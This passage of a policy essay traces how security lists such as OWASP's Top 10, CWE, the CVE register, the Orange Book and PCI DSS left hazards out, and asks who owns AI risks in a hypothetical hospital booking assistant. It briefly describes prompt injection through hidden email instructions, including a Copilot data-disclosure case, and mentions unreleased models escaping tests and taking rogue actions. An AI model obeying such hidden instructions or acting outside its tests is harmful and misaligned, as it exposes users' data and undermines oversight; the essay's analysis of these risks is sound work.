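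The two reasons may still be connected. OWASP warned in 2007 that its method favoured what security researchers discover. A researcher who finds a flaw in a popular program can report it to a public register, but one hospital's unchanged password isn't a flaw in any program and would probably never enter the figures. If so, counting flaws in software had already pushed configuration down the ranking before OWASP's editors looked at it.

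In 2010, OWASP changed the list to rank risks instead of ranking weaknesses by how common they were. The editors concluded that configuration "clearly merits re-inclusion" as an organisational risk, since an intruder does the same damage whether the programmer or the administrator made the mistake. During the three years the entry was missing, OWASP referred readers to its development and testing guides, so a careful reader could still find advice.

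The table tracks six hazards across the editions. A dash means the hazard had no entry of its own, although a broader entry may have mentioned it.

| Hazard | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2017 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure configuration | 10 | – | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Buffer overflows and other memory errors | 5 | – | – | – | – | Near miss | Near miss |
| Denial of service | 9 | – | – | – | – | Near miss | Near miss |
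| Faulty error handling | 7 | 6 | – | – | – | – | 10 |
| Outdated components, later the whole supply chain | – | – | – | 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| CSRF | – | 5 | 5 | 8 | – | – | – |

OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) ranks configuration second, although the list's editors once considered it outside their subject. OWASP attributes the rise to the growing share of an application's behaviour that depends on settings. It reports that 3% of tested applications had at least one of the 16 weaknesses now grouped under configuration.

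### Hazards that OWASP left to others

A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess overwrites whatever is next to it. An attacker can choose the excess data to make the program run their own instructions. When OWASP removed its entry on buffer overflows in 2007, it called these errors "extremely serious" for programs in languages such as C, but said that the security organisations SANS and CERT and the makers of programming tools already dealt with them.

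That was a sound reason, because most web programmers use languages that manage memory for them and so have little opportunity to make the mistake. OWASP also told the others where to look. But some risk remained. OWASP's *A11:2021* (2021) points out that the languages themselves run on software written in older languages that do have memory errors. A web programmer can't repair that software but can install updates to it, much as the firm behind the hospital's assistant depends on the model developer for a better model.

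The 2021 figures also show how much a hazard's apparent size depends on where someone counts it.

| | Denial of service | Memory errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average incidence in tested applications | 4.89% | 1.16% |
| Entries in the public CVE register | 973 | 16,184 |
| Average impact score | 5.9 | 8.1 |

Denial of service, which means making a system unavailable, was about four times as common as memory errors in the tests, but memory errors had nearly 17 times as many entries as denial of service in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) register. The tests covered applications, while the register also covers operating systems, browsers and other programs in which memory errors are common. Someone who used only one of these sources would have ranked the two hazards in the wrong order for readers of the other.

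OWASP's reasons for leaving out denial of service changed over time. In 2007 it ranked only 17th in MITRE's data. In 2021 OWASP considered it at length and decided that other risks were more common and did more damage. In 2025 the editors preferred categories that describe causes, and they gave denial of service as an example of a symptom. Sorting by cause suits a programmer, because a slow database query, an oversized file or a missing limit can overload a server, and each needs a different repair. But a hospital manager who wants to know what could shut down the booking system would look for the symptom.

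Error handling was off the list longer than any other hazard in the table that returned. OWASP dropped it in 2010 because error messages that reveal technical details usually do little harm, and because the restored configuration entry covered the settings that hide them. The 2025 entry, Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions, also covers programs that "fail open", meaning they allow an action when the check on it breaks down. Suppose the hospital's booking software asks another server whether a user may cancel an appointment. If that server doesn't answer and the software cancels the appointment anyway, hiding the error message won't protect the patient. The 2010 list still covered the part of the hazard that administrators could fix through settings, but the part in the program's logic had no clear place until the 2025 entry.

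### When a supplier removes the problem

OWASP removed some entries from its list because someone other than the list's readers had dealt with the hazard. The third entry in 2007 was malicious file execution, in which an attacker tricks an application into running a file the attacker chose. Many applications written in PHP had this flaw. PHP's makers then shipped the language with safer default settings, the flaw became less common, and OWASP removed the entry in 2010.

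CSRF took longer. OWASP's *Top 10 2013-Release Notes* (2013) reports its move from fifth to eighth place, and the editors believed six years on the list had led organisations and the makers of web frameworks (ready-made code on which programmers build applications) to concentrate on it. OWASP (2017) then dropped CSRF because the data no longer supported keeping it. The 2007 decision to list CSRF despite its rank of 36th seems to have helped, though the notes don't prove that the list caused the improvement.

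Both cases support narrow lists for a reason besides saving readers' time. A list for application programmers can put pressure on their suppliers, because thousands of customers ask for the same protection. One change to a framework can then protect every application that uses it. The same could happen with prompt injection if many firms demanded models that resist it better.

The pressure works best when customers can check what the supplier did. Anyone could install the new version of PHP, look at the default settings and try the old attack again. The firm behind the hospital's assistant can try malicious emails on a new version of the model, but it has no similar way to check whether fewer of the developer's employees can now copy the weights.

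### From outdated components to the supply chain

Programmers build most applications partly from components that other people wrote. In 2010, OWASP's web list mentioned the danger of components with known flaws only within its entry on configuration. The 2013 list gave the danger its own entry, a change that OWASP's *Top 10 2013-Introduction* (2013) describes as "pulling it out of the obscurity of the fine print". Before then, someone who taught from the headings or built a test for each one could easily have missed it.

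The entry still covered only part of what can go wrong with a supplier. A firm can check its components' version numbers against a register of known flaws and replace the old ones. This doesn't help if an intruder alters a component while its maker is building it, because the newest version is then the dangerous one. In 2020, investigators found that intruders had done this to the network-management company SolarWinds, whose customers installed the altered software as a routine update. OWASP widened the entry in 2025 to cover the whole supply chain, including the systems that build and distribute software.

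OWASP had little test data on the new category. The category contained only 5 weakness types, against an average of 25, and had the fewest occurrences of all ten. OWASP attributed the low count to the difficulty of testing. The category also had the highest average scores for how easily attackers could exploit a flaw and how much damage they could do. Half of the practitioners who answered OWASP's survey ranked it first, according to a commentary in SC Media.

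The change also makes developers responsible for more than the code they write, as Brian Glas, one of the project's leaders, observes in *OWASP updates Top 10 list, supply chain risks now top concern* (Hipolito, 2025). They can choose their components carefully and restrict who can change their own build system, but they can't inspect every supplier's build system. The widened entry is therefore still a list of things the buyer can do, like the supply-chain entry in OWASP's LLM list.

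Broader entries give programmers less specific guidance. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), written from a penetration tester's viewpoint, criticizes the categories for becoming steadily broader and less concrete, and notes that half of them now cover more than 30 weakness types each. The first editions listed flaws that needed immediate repair, whereas OWASP now presents the list mainly as a way to raise awareness. A programmer who reads "injection", a category that covers 38 weakness types, has more to look up than one who reads "check what users type before you pass it to the database".

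OWASP argues that a list of ten specific weaknesses would be partly useless to many readers, because some weaknesses don't occur in every programming language. With categories, companies can pick the weaknesses that apply to them. But the ten categories still leave out about three quarters of MITRE's catalogue, covering 248 of its 968 weakness types.

### Near misses and the survey

OWASP's web project has published the hazards that narrowly missed its top ten, because the list's headings don't show what the editors considered and rejected. The 2021 edition has a "next steps" page on code quality, denial of service and memory errors. Each entry has a description, advice, an example of an attack and the data behind the editors' decision. OWASP recommends these entries to organisations with mature security programmes, and to consultants and toolmakers who want to cover more than the ten.

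A lack of resilience, memory errors and careless trust in AI-written code narrowly missed the 2025 OWASP top ten, according to longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*. Stack Overflow's *Making the OWASP top ten in the vibe code era* (2026) describes the last two as awareness items. OWASP could thus respond to a new way of programming without first collecting years of test results or removing one of the ten existing categories.

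MITRE did something similar with its list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. Participants voted on 41 candidates in 2010, and MITRE's *On the Cusp* (2010) names the 16 that missed the list. MITRE says a candidate may have missed it because voters thought it uncommon or unimportant, or because too few people voted for it. OWASP could attach a similar page to its LLM list without taking space from the ten entries, and the hospital's security chief could then check whether the editors had discussed employees who copy weights.

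Publishing near misses helps only with hazards that somebody proposed. OWASP has used a survey since 2017 to find others. That year's survey received more than 500 responses, which led to two entries: insecure deserialization, in which a program rebuilds stored data without checking it, and insufficient logging and monitoring. These weren't the respondents' top two choices, because OWASP had already included some of the most popular ones based on its data.

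The survey exists because test data is always somewhat out of date. Researchers have to discover a weakness, find a way to test for it, build the test into automated tools and run it on many applications. For the 2025 edition, contributors sent results going back to 2021 from more than 2.8 million applications. If researchers discovered a weakness in 2022 and toolmakers needed three years to automate the test, it would barely appear in the data, however common it was.

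Some hazards may never appear in test data. An automated tool that attacks an application from outside and examines the response can't detect whether an alarm went off in the hospital's security office or whether anyone was there to hear it. OWASP says that logging and alerting failures "will always be underrepresented in the data", and practitioners voted the category onto the list again in 2025.

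OWASP fills eight of the ten entries in its web list from data and reserves two for the survey, so a hazard with no data can still get an entry if enough practitioners name it. In the LLM list, by contrast, votes and incidents both contribute to the rank of every entry. Reserving places is a better way to include hazards that tests can't detect, such as poor logging, which most web programmers have probably met at work. It doesn't help with hazards that practitioners can't see either.

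The data a project collects also depends on what it asks contributors. OWASP analysed about 30 weakness types in 2017, almost 400 in 2021 and 589 in 2025, when it accepted data on any type. It therefore got more data partly by asking a more open question. An AI project that asks firms only about prompts, outputs and permissions would receive plenty of data on those subjects and could wrongly assume the data was complete.

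### Two safe computers and an unsafe network

Joining the parts of a system can create a danger even when each part has been checked against a good standard. The US Defense Department faced this problem in the 1980s. Its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, rated computers from D, the weakest class, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. The higher a computer's class, the wider the range of secrecy levels the department could trust it to keep separate.

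The levels here are Top Secret, Secret and Confidential, from highest to lowest. Suppose system A holds Top Secret and Secret data, and all its users are cleared for at least Secret. System B holds Secret and Confidential data, and some of its users are cleared only for Confidential. No computer is perfectly secure, but officials have accepted the chance of a leak between neighbouring levels in each system. They then connect A and B with a link that carries only Secret data.

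Millen (1991), in *The Cascading Problem*, describes how linking systems A and B could cause a leak. Malicious software in A relabels a Top Secret document as Secret. The document can then pass through the link to B, where more malicious software relabels it as Confidential and releases it. Someone with the lowest clearance can now read a Top Secret document, although neither system was approved to hold both Top Secret and Confidential material.

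Officials measured such dangers with a risk index, the gap between the most sensitive data and the least trusted user. In a simplified version, Confidential counts as 1, Secret as 2 and Top Secret as 3. The risk index of moving data down from level *a* to level *b* is then

R(*a*, *b*) = *a* − *b*.

System A has to withstand a risk of 3 − 2 = 1, and system B a risk of 2 − 1 = 1. Suppose each has a resistance of 1, which is just enough. The path through both systems runs from Top Secret to Confidential, so its risk is 3 − 1 = 2.

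Millen makes the worst-case assumption that the combined resistance equals that of the strongest system the attacker has to defeat. Here that is max(1, 1) = 1, which is less than 2, so the network has a cascading problem. Officials could remove the problem by replacing either system with one of resistance 2, which would raise the path's resistance to max(1, 2) = 2, or by disconnecting the two systems.

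One could object that this is too pessimistic, because the attacker has to get malicious software into both systems and make the two programs cooperate. Millen discusses an argument by Lee that defeating two systems with independent flaws may be as hard as defeating one system of the next higher class. Suppose each system has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can use. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both systems have one is 1 in 10,000. But if both run the same operating system, one flaw may open both, and the chance stays near 1 in 100. Lee acknowledged that independence is hard to demonstrate in practice.

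Others argued that staff already carried tapes from one computer to another without anyone worrying about cascades. Millen replied that if they did so routinely, the same risk might deserve attention there too.

A network's managers can look for cascades without examining each computer in detail. The simplest test is to compare the ranges of levels that the systems handle. If all the levels can be ranked in a single order, no cascade is possible when, in every pair of systems, one range lies within the other or the two have no level in common. A and B fail the test because they share only Secret. Failing doesn't prove there is a problem, since the test ignores which systems are connected. A more exact method is to draw the network as a graph and use an algorithm to find the path with the least resistance.

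The simple test can miss a cascade when documents have categories, such as project names, as well as levels, because their labels can no longer all be ranked in a single order. Millen gives an example of three systems that pass the test and still have a cascade. The attacker defeats a weak system, passes the document through a strong one that only adds a category to its label, and then defeats another weak system. The strong system offers no protection because it is allowed to add a category, which makes the document more restricted. Researchers later found a stricter condition that rules out such cases.

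Two experts separately raised the cascading problem at a Defense Department workshop in 1985. It first appeared in print in the National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Network Interpretation* (1987), which extended the Orange Book to networks. Evaluators can rate a network as a single system if one authority is responsible for all of it. A rating may be impractical when different authorities approved the parts, and the official who approves the connection then has to accept the risk of judging it without one.

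This only partly fixed the problem. A companion guideline on network environments covered the advice on connected systems, but 11 years after the first Orange Book, the National Computer Security Center's *Use of the TCSEC for Complex, Evolving, Multipolicy Systems* (1994) still reported that guidance was lacking and that cascading risk was a problem.

The hospital's assistant could have a similar problem. The model's developer might test the model assuming that a person reads each answer before anything happens, while the software firm might test its application assuming that the model disregards instructions in emails. Both could pass their tests, and a malicious email could still make the assistant cancel appointments, because neither assumption holds once the two products work together. A longer list of flaws in the model or the application wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because somebody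 has to compare the assumptions to find it.

The Defense Department could require every system's managers to state its range of security levels on the same scale, and it could forbid a connection between systems. AI developers, software firms and hospitals have no common scale for how far a model can be trusted with untrusted text. Still, Millen's simple test needs only a few facts about each system, and a developer could likewise publish the conditions under which it tested a model without revealing how it trained the model.

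### Hardware in the catalogue of weaknesses

A catalogue without a fixed length can grow more easily than a top-ten list. MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which describes types of mistake, such as buffer overflows. The CVE register numbers particular flaws in particular products, such as a buffer overflow in one version of one browser.

CWE started in 2006 as a catalogue of software weaknesses and added hardware design weaknesses in version 4.0, in February 2020. Until then, chip makers relied on their own design rules and published their own warnings. Individual chip flaws could already get CVE numbers, including Meltdown and Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018. Both let one program read another's data by exploiting the way processors run some instructions early. But designers had no public catalogue of the types of mistake behind such flaws.

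The change probably came about partly because of the attention Meltdown and Spectre attracted, and partly because chip makers, including Intel, wanted common terms for teaching and testing. MITRE now also publishes a separate list of the most important hardware weaknesses, so chip designers don't have to search through web programming mistakes, and chip designers and web programmers can still use the same numbering system.

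MITRE (2025) counted 943 weaknesses in the catalogue that spring. The latest update had added three entries, substantially changed 135 and removed none. Because the editors can add an entry without removing another, they don't have to decide whether a chip flaw matters more than a database flaw, but the catalogue is so long that few people will read all of it.

CWE also avoids the problem that made RAND's references to "LLM10: Model Theft" misleading. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2004 Category A10* keeps the old configuration entry under its permanent number, 731, with a warning not to classify new flaws under it, so anyone who finds the number in an old document can still learn what it meant. OWASP could do the same for retired entries in its AI lists.

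MITRE has begun to add weaknesses that involve generative AI. Two from 2024 concern software that fails to check a model's output or to separate untrusted text from a prompt. Both are mistakes in the program around the model, so they are closer to OWASP's application list than to a catalogue of training problems.

### Cloud services and AI models in the CVE register

The CVE register was originally most useful to people who installed software on their own computers and could replace a faulty version. If a cloud service has a flaw, the provider fixes it on its own servers and customers have nothing to install, so for many years the register's rules largely excluded such flaws.

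Cloud providers published notices about some flaws but not others. Researchers described flaws on their blogs, and in 2022 the security company Wiz and others opened a public database to collect them. Apart from this database, customers had no standard way to compare providers or find out whether a past flaw might have exposed their data.

Customers may need to act on a flaw in a cloud service even when they have no patch to install. In August 2021, Wiz disclosed a flaw in Cosmos DB, a Microsoft cloud database, that let outsiders obtain the keys to customers' data. Microsoft repaired the service, but customers still had to replace their keys because someone might have kept copies. Researchers used such cases to argue for a common register of cloud flaws.

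The rules loosened in stages. In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would publish CVE entries for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act. New rules for the whole register took effect that August. Under these rules, organisations that assign CVE numbers must not decide whether to assign one based only on the type of technology, and the examples listed include cloud services and AI.

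An AI system can therefore get a CVE entry, but only for a flaw that qualifies as a vulnerability in an identifiable product. In June 2025, Microsoft published an entry for its 365 Copilot assistant after researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make it disclose confidential data without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft had already fixed the service on its own servers. Two years earlier, Sotiropoulos had said that the register would have to change before it could accommodate such attacks, but this one, which was both a prompt injection and a cloud flaw, received an entry.

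The other hazards in the hospital example fit less well.

| Hazard | Could it get a CVE entry? |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in an email | Yes, if the assistant's supplier or another assigner accepts it as a vulnerability |
| An employee copies the weights | Probably not for the theft itself; a software flaw that made it possible could |
| A backdoor added in training | Possibly, if somebody identifies it in a released model |
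| An unreleased model leaves its test | Not for the escape itself; a flaw that the model exploited in somebody's software could |

The table reflects the purpose of the register, which records flaws in products, not everything that happens to their makers. At the model level, what counts as a flaw is also largely a matter of judgement. If users can talk a model into giving advice that its developer trained it to refuse, one developer may regard this as a broken security rule and another as an ordinary limitation of the model. The company that makes a product often makes the first decision on whether to assign a number, so similar behaviour could have an entry for one model and none for another.

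### A separate list for APIs

Giving a subject its own list can work better than widening an existing one. By 2017, many web applications were collections of small services that exchanged data through APIs. OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Release Notes* (2017) explains that older code, written on the assumption that only trusted programs would call it, was now open to requests from the internet. The first draft of the 2017 list had an entry called Underprotected APIs, but the final version didn't. OWASP published a separate API Security Top 10 in 2019 and a second edition in 2023.

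The first entry in both editions is broken object-level authorisation. Suppose a patient requests their own appointment, number 5001, from the hospital's booking API, then changes the number to 5002 and receives somebody else's. The software checked that the patient was logged in but not whose appointment it was. The web list covers this under broken access control, along with dozens of other weaknesses, while the API list describes the exact check the programmer has to add.

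The new list also brought back denial of service. Its fourth entry, which OWASP renamed Unrestricted Resource Consumption in 2023, covers APIs that let a caller use too much computing power or run up a bill. OWASP had dropped denial of service from the web list in 2007, so the hazard had gone 12 years without a numbered entry in either list. Programs can send an API thousands of requests a minute, so limits on use are a more obvious concern there than on an ordinary web page.

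The split succeeded in giving neglected hazards specific advice and an editor who keeps it up to date. It is harder to tell whether it reduced break-ins, since the number of APIs was growing at the same time. It helped that many people read both lists or worked in the same office as someone who read the other. A programmer who read about access control in one list and appointment numbers in the other could apply both to the same code. The overlap took some extra time to read but left no doubt about who should act.

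A separate list on AI developers would share fewer readers with the LLM list. OWASP would need to tell application programmers what to ask a supplier, and tell the AI developer's security staff which measures to take.

### What is different about AI

The older security taxonomies took anywhere from a few years to well over a decade to cover what they had left out. Configuration returned to the web list after three years and error handling after fifteen. Guidance on networks followed the Orange Book after four years, and CWE added hardware after fourteen. These periods aren't strictly comparable, because some count from a deliberate removal and others from the start of a taxonomy that was never meant to cover the hazard.

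In nearly all these cases, people outside the supplier could examine what the list had left out. Testers could find a badly configured server. Researchers could buy a processor and measure how it behaved, or open an account with a cloud provider and look for ways into other accounts. This gave them evidence to use in pressing a taxonomy's editors for a change. Officials at the Defense Department couldn't see every flaw in their computers, but they knew which systems were connected and what each was allowed to hold.

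Researchers can rent an AI model in the same way. They can use an API to find prompt injections, try to imitate the model or show that it leaks part of its weights. Flaws found this way will probably enter public registers as cloud flaws did, and some already have. An account with the developer doesn't let anyone inspect its storage servers, training data or staff permissions. Editors depend on developers' disclosures, employees' reports and what outside reviewers are allowed to publish for information about those.

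Disclosure can improve without outsiders seeing everything. Microsoft, for example, decided to assign identifying numbers to flaws in its cloud services that only it could repair, which gave customers a record they would otherwise have lacked. AI developers could do the same for break-ins, tampering with training data and models escaping test environments. But unless somebody could check, developers would still choose what to report, and they have the most reason to withhold the most embarrassing incidents.

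AI taxonomies also change faster. OWASP has published three editions of its LLM list in about three years, compared with seven editions of its web list between 2004 and 2025. Frequent revision gives editors more chances to restore an entry, but also to lose one, as they did with the theft of model weights.

A slow repair would also be more harmful for some AI hazards. An administrator who learned about default passwords in 2010 could change them that afternoon and shut out any intruder who still relied on them. A developer that tightens access to its weights after three years can prevent the next theft, but it can't recover a copy taken in the meantime.

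## Who becomes responsible for a risk that no list covers

When a hazard appears on no list, one party may be able to prevent it, another may have a duty to, and a third may bear the loss. If an employee of the developer in the hospital example sells a model's weights, only the developer could have stopped the sale, but the buyer may use the copy to defraud people who have never heard of the developer. Risk managers use the term "risk owner" for someone with both the duty and the authority to deal with a risk.

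| Route | How it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the asset | Whoever holds the weights, data or server is best placed to protect it | Other people may bear most of the loss, so the holder may do too little |
| Contract | A supplier promises its customer certain safeguards | People outside the contract get no promise |
| Shared responsibility table | Supplier and customer divide a list of safeguards | A safeguard missing from the list has no row |
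| Standard that cites a list | Auditors or business partners insist on the listed items | Unlisted hazards lose priority |
| Statute | A legislature gives some companies a duty | Thresholds and definitions leave out other companies and harms |
| Liability after harm | A court makes somebody pay | The victim has to discover the harm and show who caused it |
| State intervention | A government investigates or sets new rules | It usually starts after an incident |

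The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, gives an example of liability after harm. A customer sued an airline that refused to honour what its chatbot had said about bereavement travel, and the airline had to pay $812.02. The ruling made the company that deployed the chatbot responsible to the customer. Whether such a company can recover the money from the chatbot's supplier depends on their contract.

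Inside a company, a risk often goes to the team whose work is closest to it. Mello, in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0*, reports on a survey that OWASP ran while planning the second edition of its LLM list. Project leader Steve Wilson was surprised that security staff wanted more advice on safety and bias. He said these subjects had not been part of an application security team's job, "but they're getting asked to help with them".

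A team does not become responsible for a risk just because it is asked to help. Suppose the hospital's managers ask the security team to ensure that the booking assistant treats all patients fairly. The team can test whether a malicious email can cancel appointments. To find out whether patients who write in broken English give up more often, it would need booking statistics and some knowledge of how to compare groups. To fix the problem, it would need the authority to change the assistant's questions. If the team lacks these, the managers have only named a contact person for the risk, and they may wrongly believe that somebody is dealing with it.

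### How OWASP's list became a duty for merchants

The payment card industry shows how a voluntary list can become compulsory. Businesses that handle card data have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It isn't a law, but card companies and banks impose it through contracts. According to SC Media's *Shedding some light on PCI DSS*, the original draft required companies to test all web-facing applications for OWASP's top ten vulnerabilities.

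OWASP's founder, Curphey (2005), warned in *OWASP Top Ten*, a mailing-list exchange, that inexperienced companies would use the list as a yardstick for testing. Saqib Ali, another subscriber, replied that OWASP couldn't force anyone to follow its list, so no company could use it as an excuse. Curphey pointed to the card standard and answered that "without any credible alternatives, implication is really a requirement".

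*PCI Requirements Soon Change Per New OWASP Top 10* (Coates, 2009) quotes a note in version 1.2.1 of the PCI standard that told companies to use the current "OWASP guide" whenever OWASP updated it. Coates took this to mean that a new Top 10 would bind companies as soon as OWASP published the final text. On that reading, OWASP's volunteers could change the duties of merchants around the world by revising the Top 10.

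The same rule would also remove duties. If a standard had required AI suppliers to follow the current OWASP LLM list, their duty to guard against an employee copying model weights could have lapsed in November 2024, when OWASP dropped its Model Theft entry, without the standards body deciding that such theft no longer mattered.

The card industry later tied its standard less closely to OWASP. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2018) cites OWASP's guide as one of three examples of good practice and sets its own minimum. That minimum still includes buffer overflows, error handling and cross-site request forgery, although OWASP had dropped all three from its web list by then.

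The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) goes further by requiring companies to counter any vulnerability they have ranked as high-risk themselves, as well as several listed kinds of common software attack. The requirement doesn't name OWASP, whose publications appear in that chapter only as guidance. Companies must also watch public sources for new vulnerabilities. This makes them responsible for some unlisted hazards, provided they look for them and rank them honestly.

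Other authorities still require organisations to act on OWASP lists. A coding standards template from Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority requires organisations to implement the safeguards against OWASP's ten API risks in critical systems. The template also requires programming languages that prevent memory errors, so it doesn't rely on the OWASP list alone.

OWASP calls its web list the bare minimum for anyone who uses it as a standard. It recommends using its longer Application Security Verification Standard instead, because testers can't directly check for some of the ten risks, such as alarms that nobody answers.

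### What happens to the budget for unlisted risks

A duty to address a listed risk can draw money away from a larger unlisted one. In an invented example, a software firm has $20,000 left to spend on security, enough to remove one of two hazards. The listed hazard causes an average loss of $10,000 a year and the unlisted one $40,000. If the firm ignores the listed hazard, it will also fail an audit and lose contracts worth $50,000.

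Removing the listed hazard therefore saves the firm $10,000 + $50,000 = $60,000, while removing the unlisted one saves $40,000. The firm will sensibly remove the listed hazard, even though the unlisted one does four times as much damage. The security team may know this and still be unable to justify removing the unlisted hazard to its managers.

The firm may also have a security budget only because of the audit. Without it, the managers might have spent the $20,000 on advertising, and both hazards would remain. So a compulsory list probably increases total security spending while making it harder to spend on risks the list omits. The balance between these effects depends on how closely the list matches the firm's real risks.

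A list can also give a company an excuse after an incident. Curphey complained that MasterCard's first response to being hacked was to say that it had passed its PCI tests. Passing a test is some evidence of care, but the test covers only what the testers looked for. A model developer could pass an audit based on a list of application risks even after an employee had copied its weights.

### Dividing the work between supplier and customer

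The PCI council requires merchants to record which requirements they meet themselves, which their suppliers meet, and which they share. Without such a record, the council says, it is "inevitable" that each side will assume the other is handling some requirement. Suppliers must provide the information when a customer asks.

The merchant stays accountable throughout. If a supplier fails to meet a requirement it took on, the council treats the merchant as having failed to meet it too. A supplier that relies on another supplier has to manage that supplier too. Under similar rules for AI, the software firm would have to check on the model's developer, and the hospital would have to check on the software firm.

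Several organisations have drawn up tables of this kind for AI. Google's *Risks*, part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), distinguishes model creators, who train or develop models, from model consumers, who build products with them. It assigns each of its 15 risks to whoever can apply the safeguards: four to creators, five to consumers and six to both. The hospital's hazards fit as follows.

| Hazard | Closest entry in Google's map | Who can mitigate it, according to Google |
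|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in an email | Prompt Injection | Creators and consumers |
| An employee copies the weights | Model Exfiltration | Creators and consumers |
| A backdoor added in training | Data Poisoning or Model Source Tampering | Creators |
| An unreleased model acts outside its test | Rogue Actions | Consumers |

Google handles the theft and the backdoor well. Its entries mention insiders, and it recommends controlling access to models and data, which Harang found missing from OWASP's entry on poisoning. Consumers share responsibility for model theft because some of them hold model weights, although the firm behind the hospital's assistant holds none.

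Google's entry on rogue actions is less satisfactory because it gives creators no responsibility for this risk. It covers accidental as well as malicious actions, but its safeguards concern an agent's permissions, its users' control over it and checks on its output. A developer that runs its own unreleased model could regard itself as the consumer and apply these safeguards. But Anthropic traced its test incidents partly to the models' own tendencies, which only the company that trains a model can change.

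The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, assigns safeguards, or "controls", instead of risks. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* counts 243 controls across 18 subject areas in the group's matrix. Some belong to the model's provider, some belong to the customer, and some are shared. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) lists five roles: the model provider, the provider of the platform that connects models to other systems, the application provider, the customer and the cloud company.

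Assigning safeguards is more precise, because protecting against one hazard, such as the malicious email, often takes several parties, but it makes the list longer. To keep this manageable, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* comes with separate guidelines for each role. The group also keeps revising the matrix. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes an update with wider coverage and a section on model security.

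The OWASP AI Exchange starts from the reader's own system. By default, the organisation that builds and deploys the system is responsible, and the reader then decides who will deal with each threat. If a supplier won't explain how it handles a threat, the reader can accept the risk, add safeguards or choose not to use the supplier.

The Exchange requires a firm that rents its model to make sure that its supplier protects the training process from poisoning. But it includes model theft only if the firm trains or fine-tunes the model and considers it intellectual property. The firm behind the hospital's assistant does not meet this condition, so its analysis leaves out the theft.

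This is reasonable if the firm counts only its own property. But a thief can use the stolen copy to develop attacks on the assistant, which could harm the hospital's patients. The Exchange could close this gap by asking firms that rent a model whether its theft from the supplier would put their users at risk.

### What a customer can verify

Once a table assigns a duty to a supplier, the customer needs a way to check whether the supplier performs it. The PCI council requires suppliers to acknowledge their responsibility in writing, and it separately requires merchants to check at least once a year whether their suppliers comply. As evidence, a supplier can show the merchant the result of a formal assessment or let the merchant's assessor examine the relevant systems.

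AI customers usually have less evidence. The first level for AI in STAR, the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry, consists of self-assessments. These let a buyer compare suppliers and later hold a company to its answers. But a developer that wrongly believes only ten people can copy its weights will state this in good faith, and the customer won't detect the mistake.

The software firm can test the model's resistance to malicious emails itself, but for access to the weights and the training data it has to rely on somebody who can go inside. It could at least ask the developer:

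- how many people can copy the weights, and how many of them could do so alone
- who has to approve a change to the training data
- whether an outside assessor has checked these answers, and when
- how soon the developer would tell customers about a theft or a backdoor

The developer could answer all four without revealing how it trains its models. A small firm may still get no reply, because a large developer can offer everyone the same terms and lose little if one customer leaves. The card industry avoided this problem by putting the duty to answer into its standard, so a merchant doesn't have to bargain for it.

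That standard also contains two rules that would suit AI developers. Companies must screen new staff who will have access to card data and use access controls to separate test systems from live ones. A standard for AI developers could require similar screening for people who can access model weights and similar separation for computers that run unreleased models.

### What the law requires and what is only proposed

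Contracts bind only those who sign them, so protection for everyone else depends mainly on law. Some of the relevant EU and US rules are in force and others are drafts. The table relies on Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) for the American proposals.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Law | Developers of general-purpose models must give firms that build on them information about the model's abilities and limits |
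| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law | Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Articles 25 and 26 | Law, with a later starting date than the duties on general-purpose models | Divides duties among suppliers, providers and deployers of high-risk systems |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Proposed | Would create a federal regulator, but without binding federal safety standards |
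| MONITOR Act (US) | Proposed | Would require approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Discussion draft | Would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

The AI Act comes closest to a chain of duties. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A hospital that puts its own name on such a system, or substantially modifies it, can become subject to the provider's duties. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, keep the system's logs and assign competent people to oversee it.

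Much of this chain probably doesn't apply to the booking assistant. Arranging ordinary appointments isn't in itself one of the act's high-risk uses, though deciding which emergency patients to treat first is. The software firm would still receive information under Article 53 to help it understand the model, but the article doesn't entitle it to learn how many of the developer's employees can copy the weights.

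If the model poses systemic risk, Article 55 requires the developer to protect it, and the act's preamble mentions model theft when discussing this protection. The developer owes this duty to the public, and the regulator enforces it. A hospital can't enforce the duty as it could a contract clause, and it may not learn what the regulator found.

In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would deal most directly with people who are not party to any of the contracts. At present, if somebody else's AI agent damages a computer, the computer's owner can try to sue but may have to prove that the developer was careless. Laws against hacking often depend on what a person intended, so they fit badly when the staff wanted something harmless and the model broke in without being told to. The draft would address this by attaching liability to the model's unintended actions.

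The discussion draft's prospects are uncertain. Transformer reports that it has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The draft could also change a great deal before a vote.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

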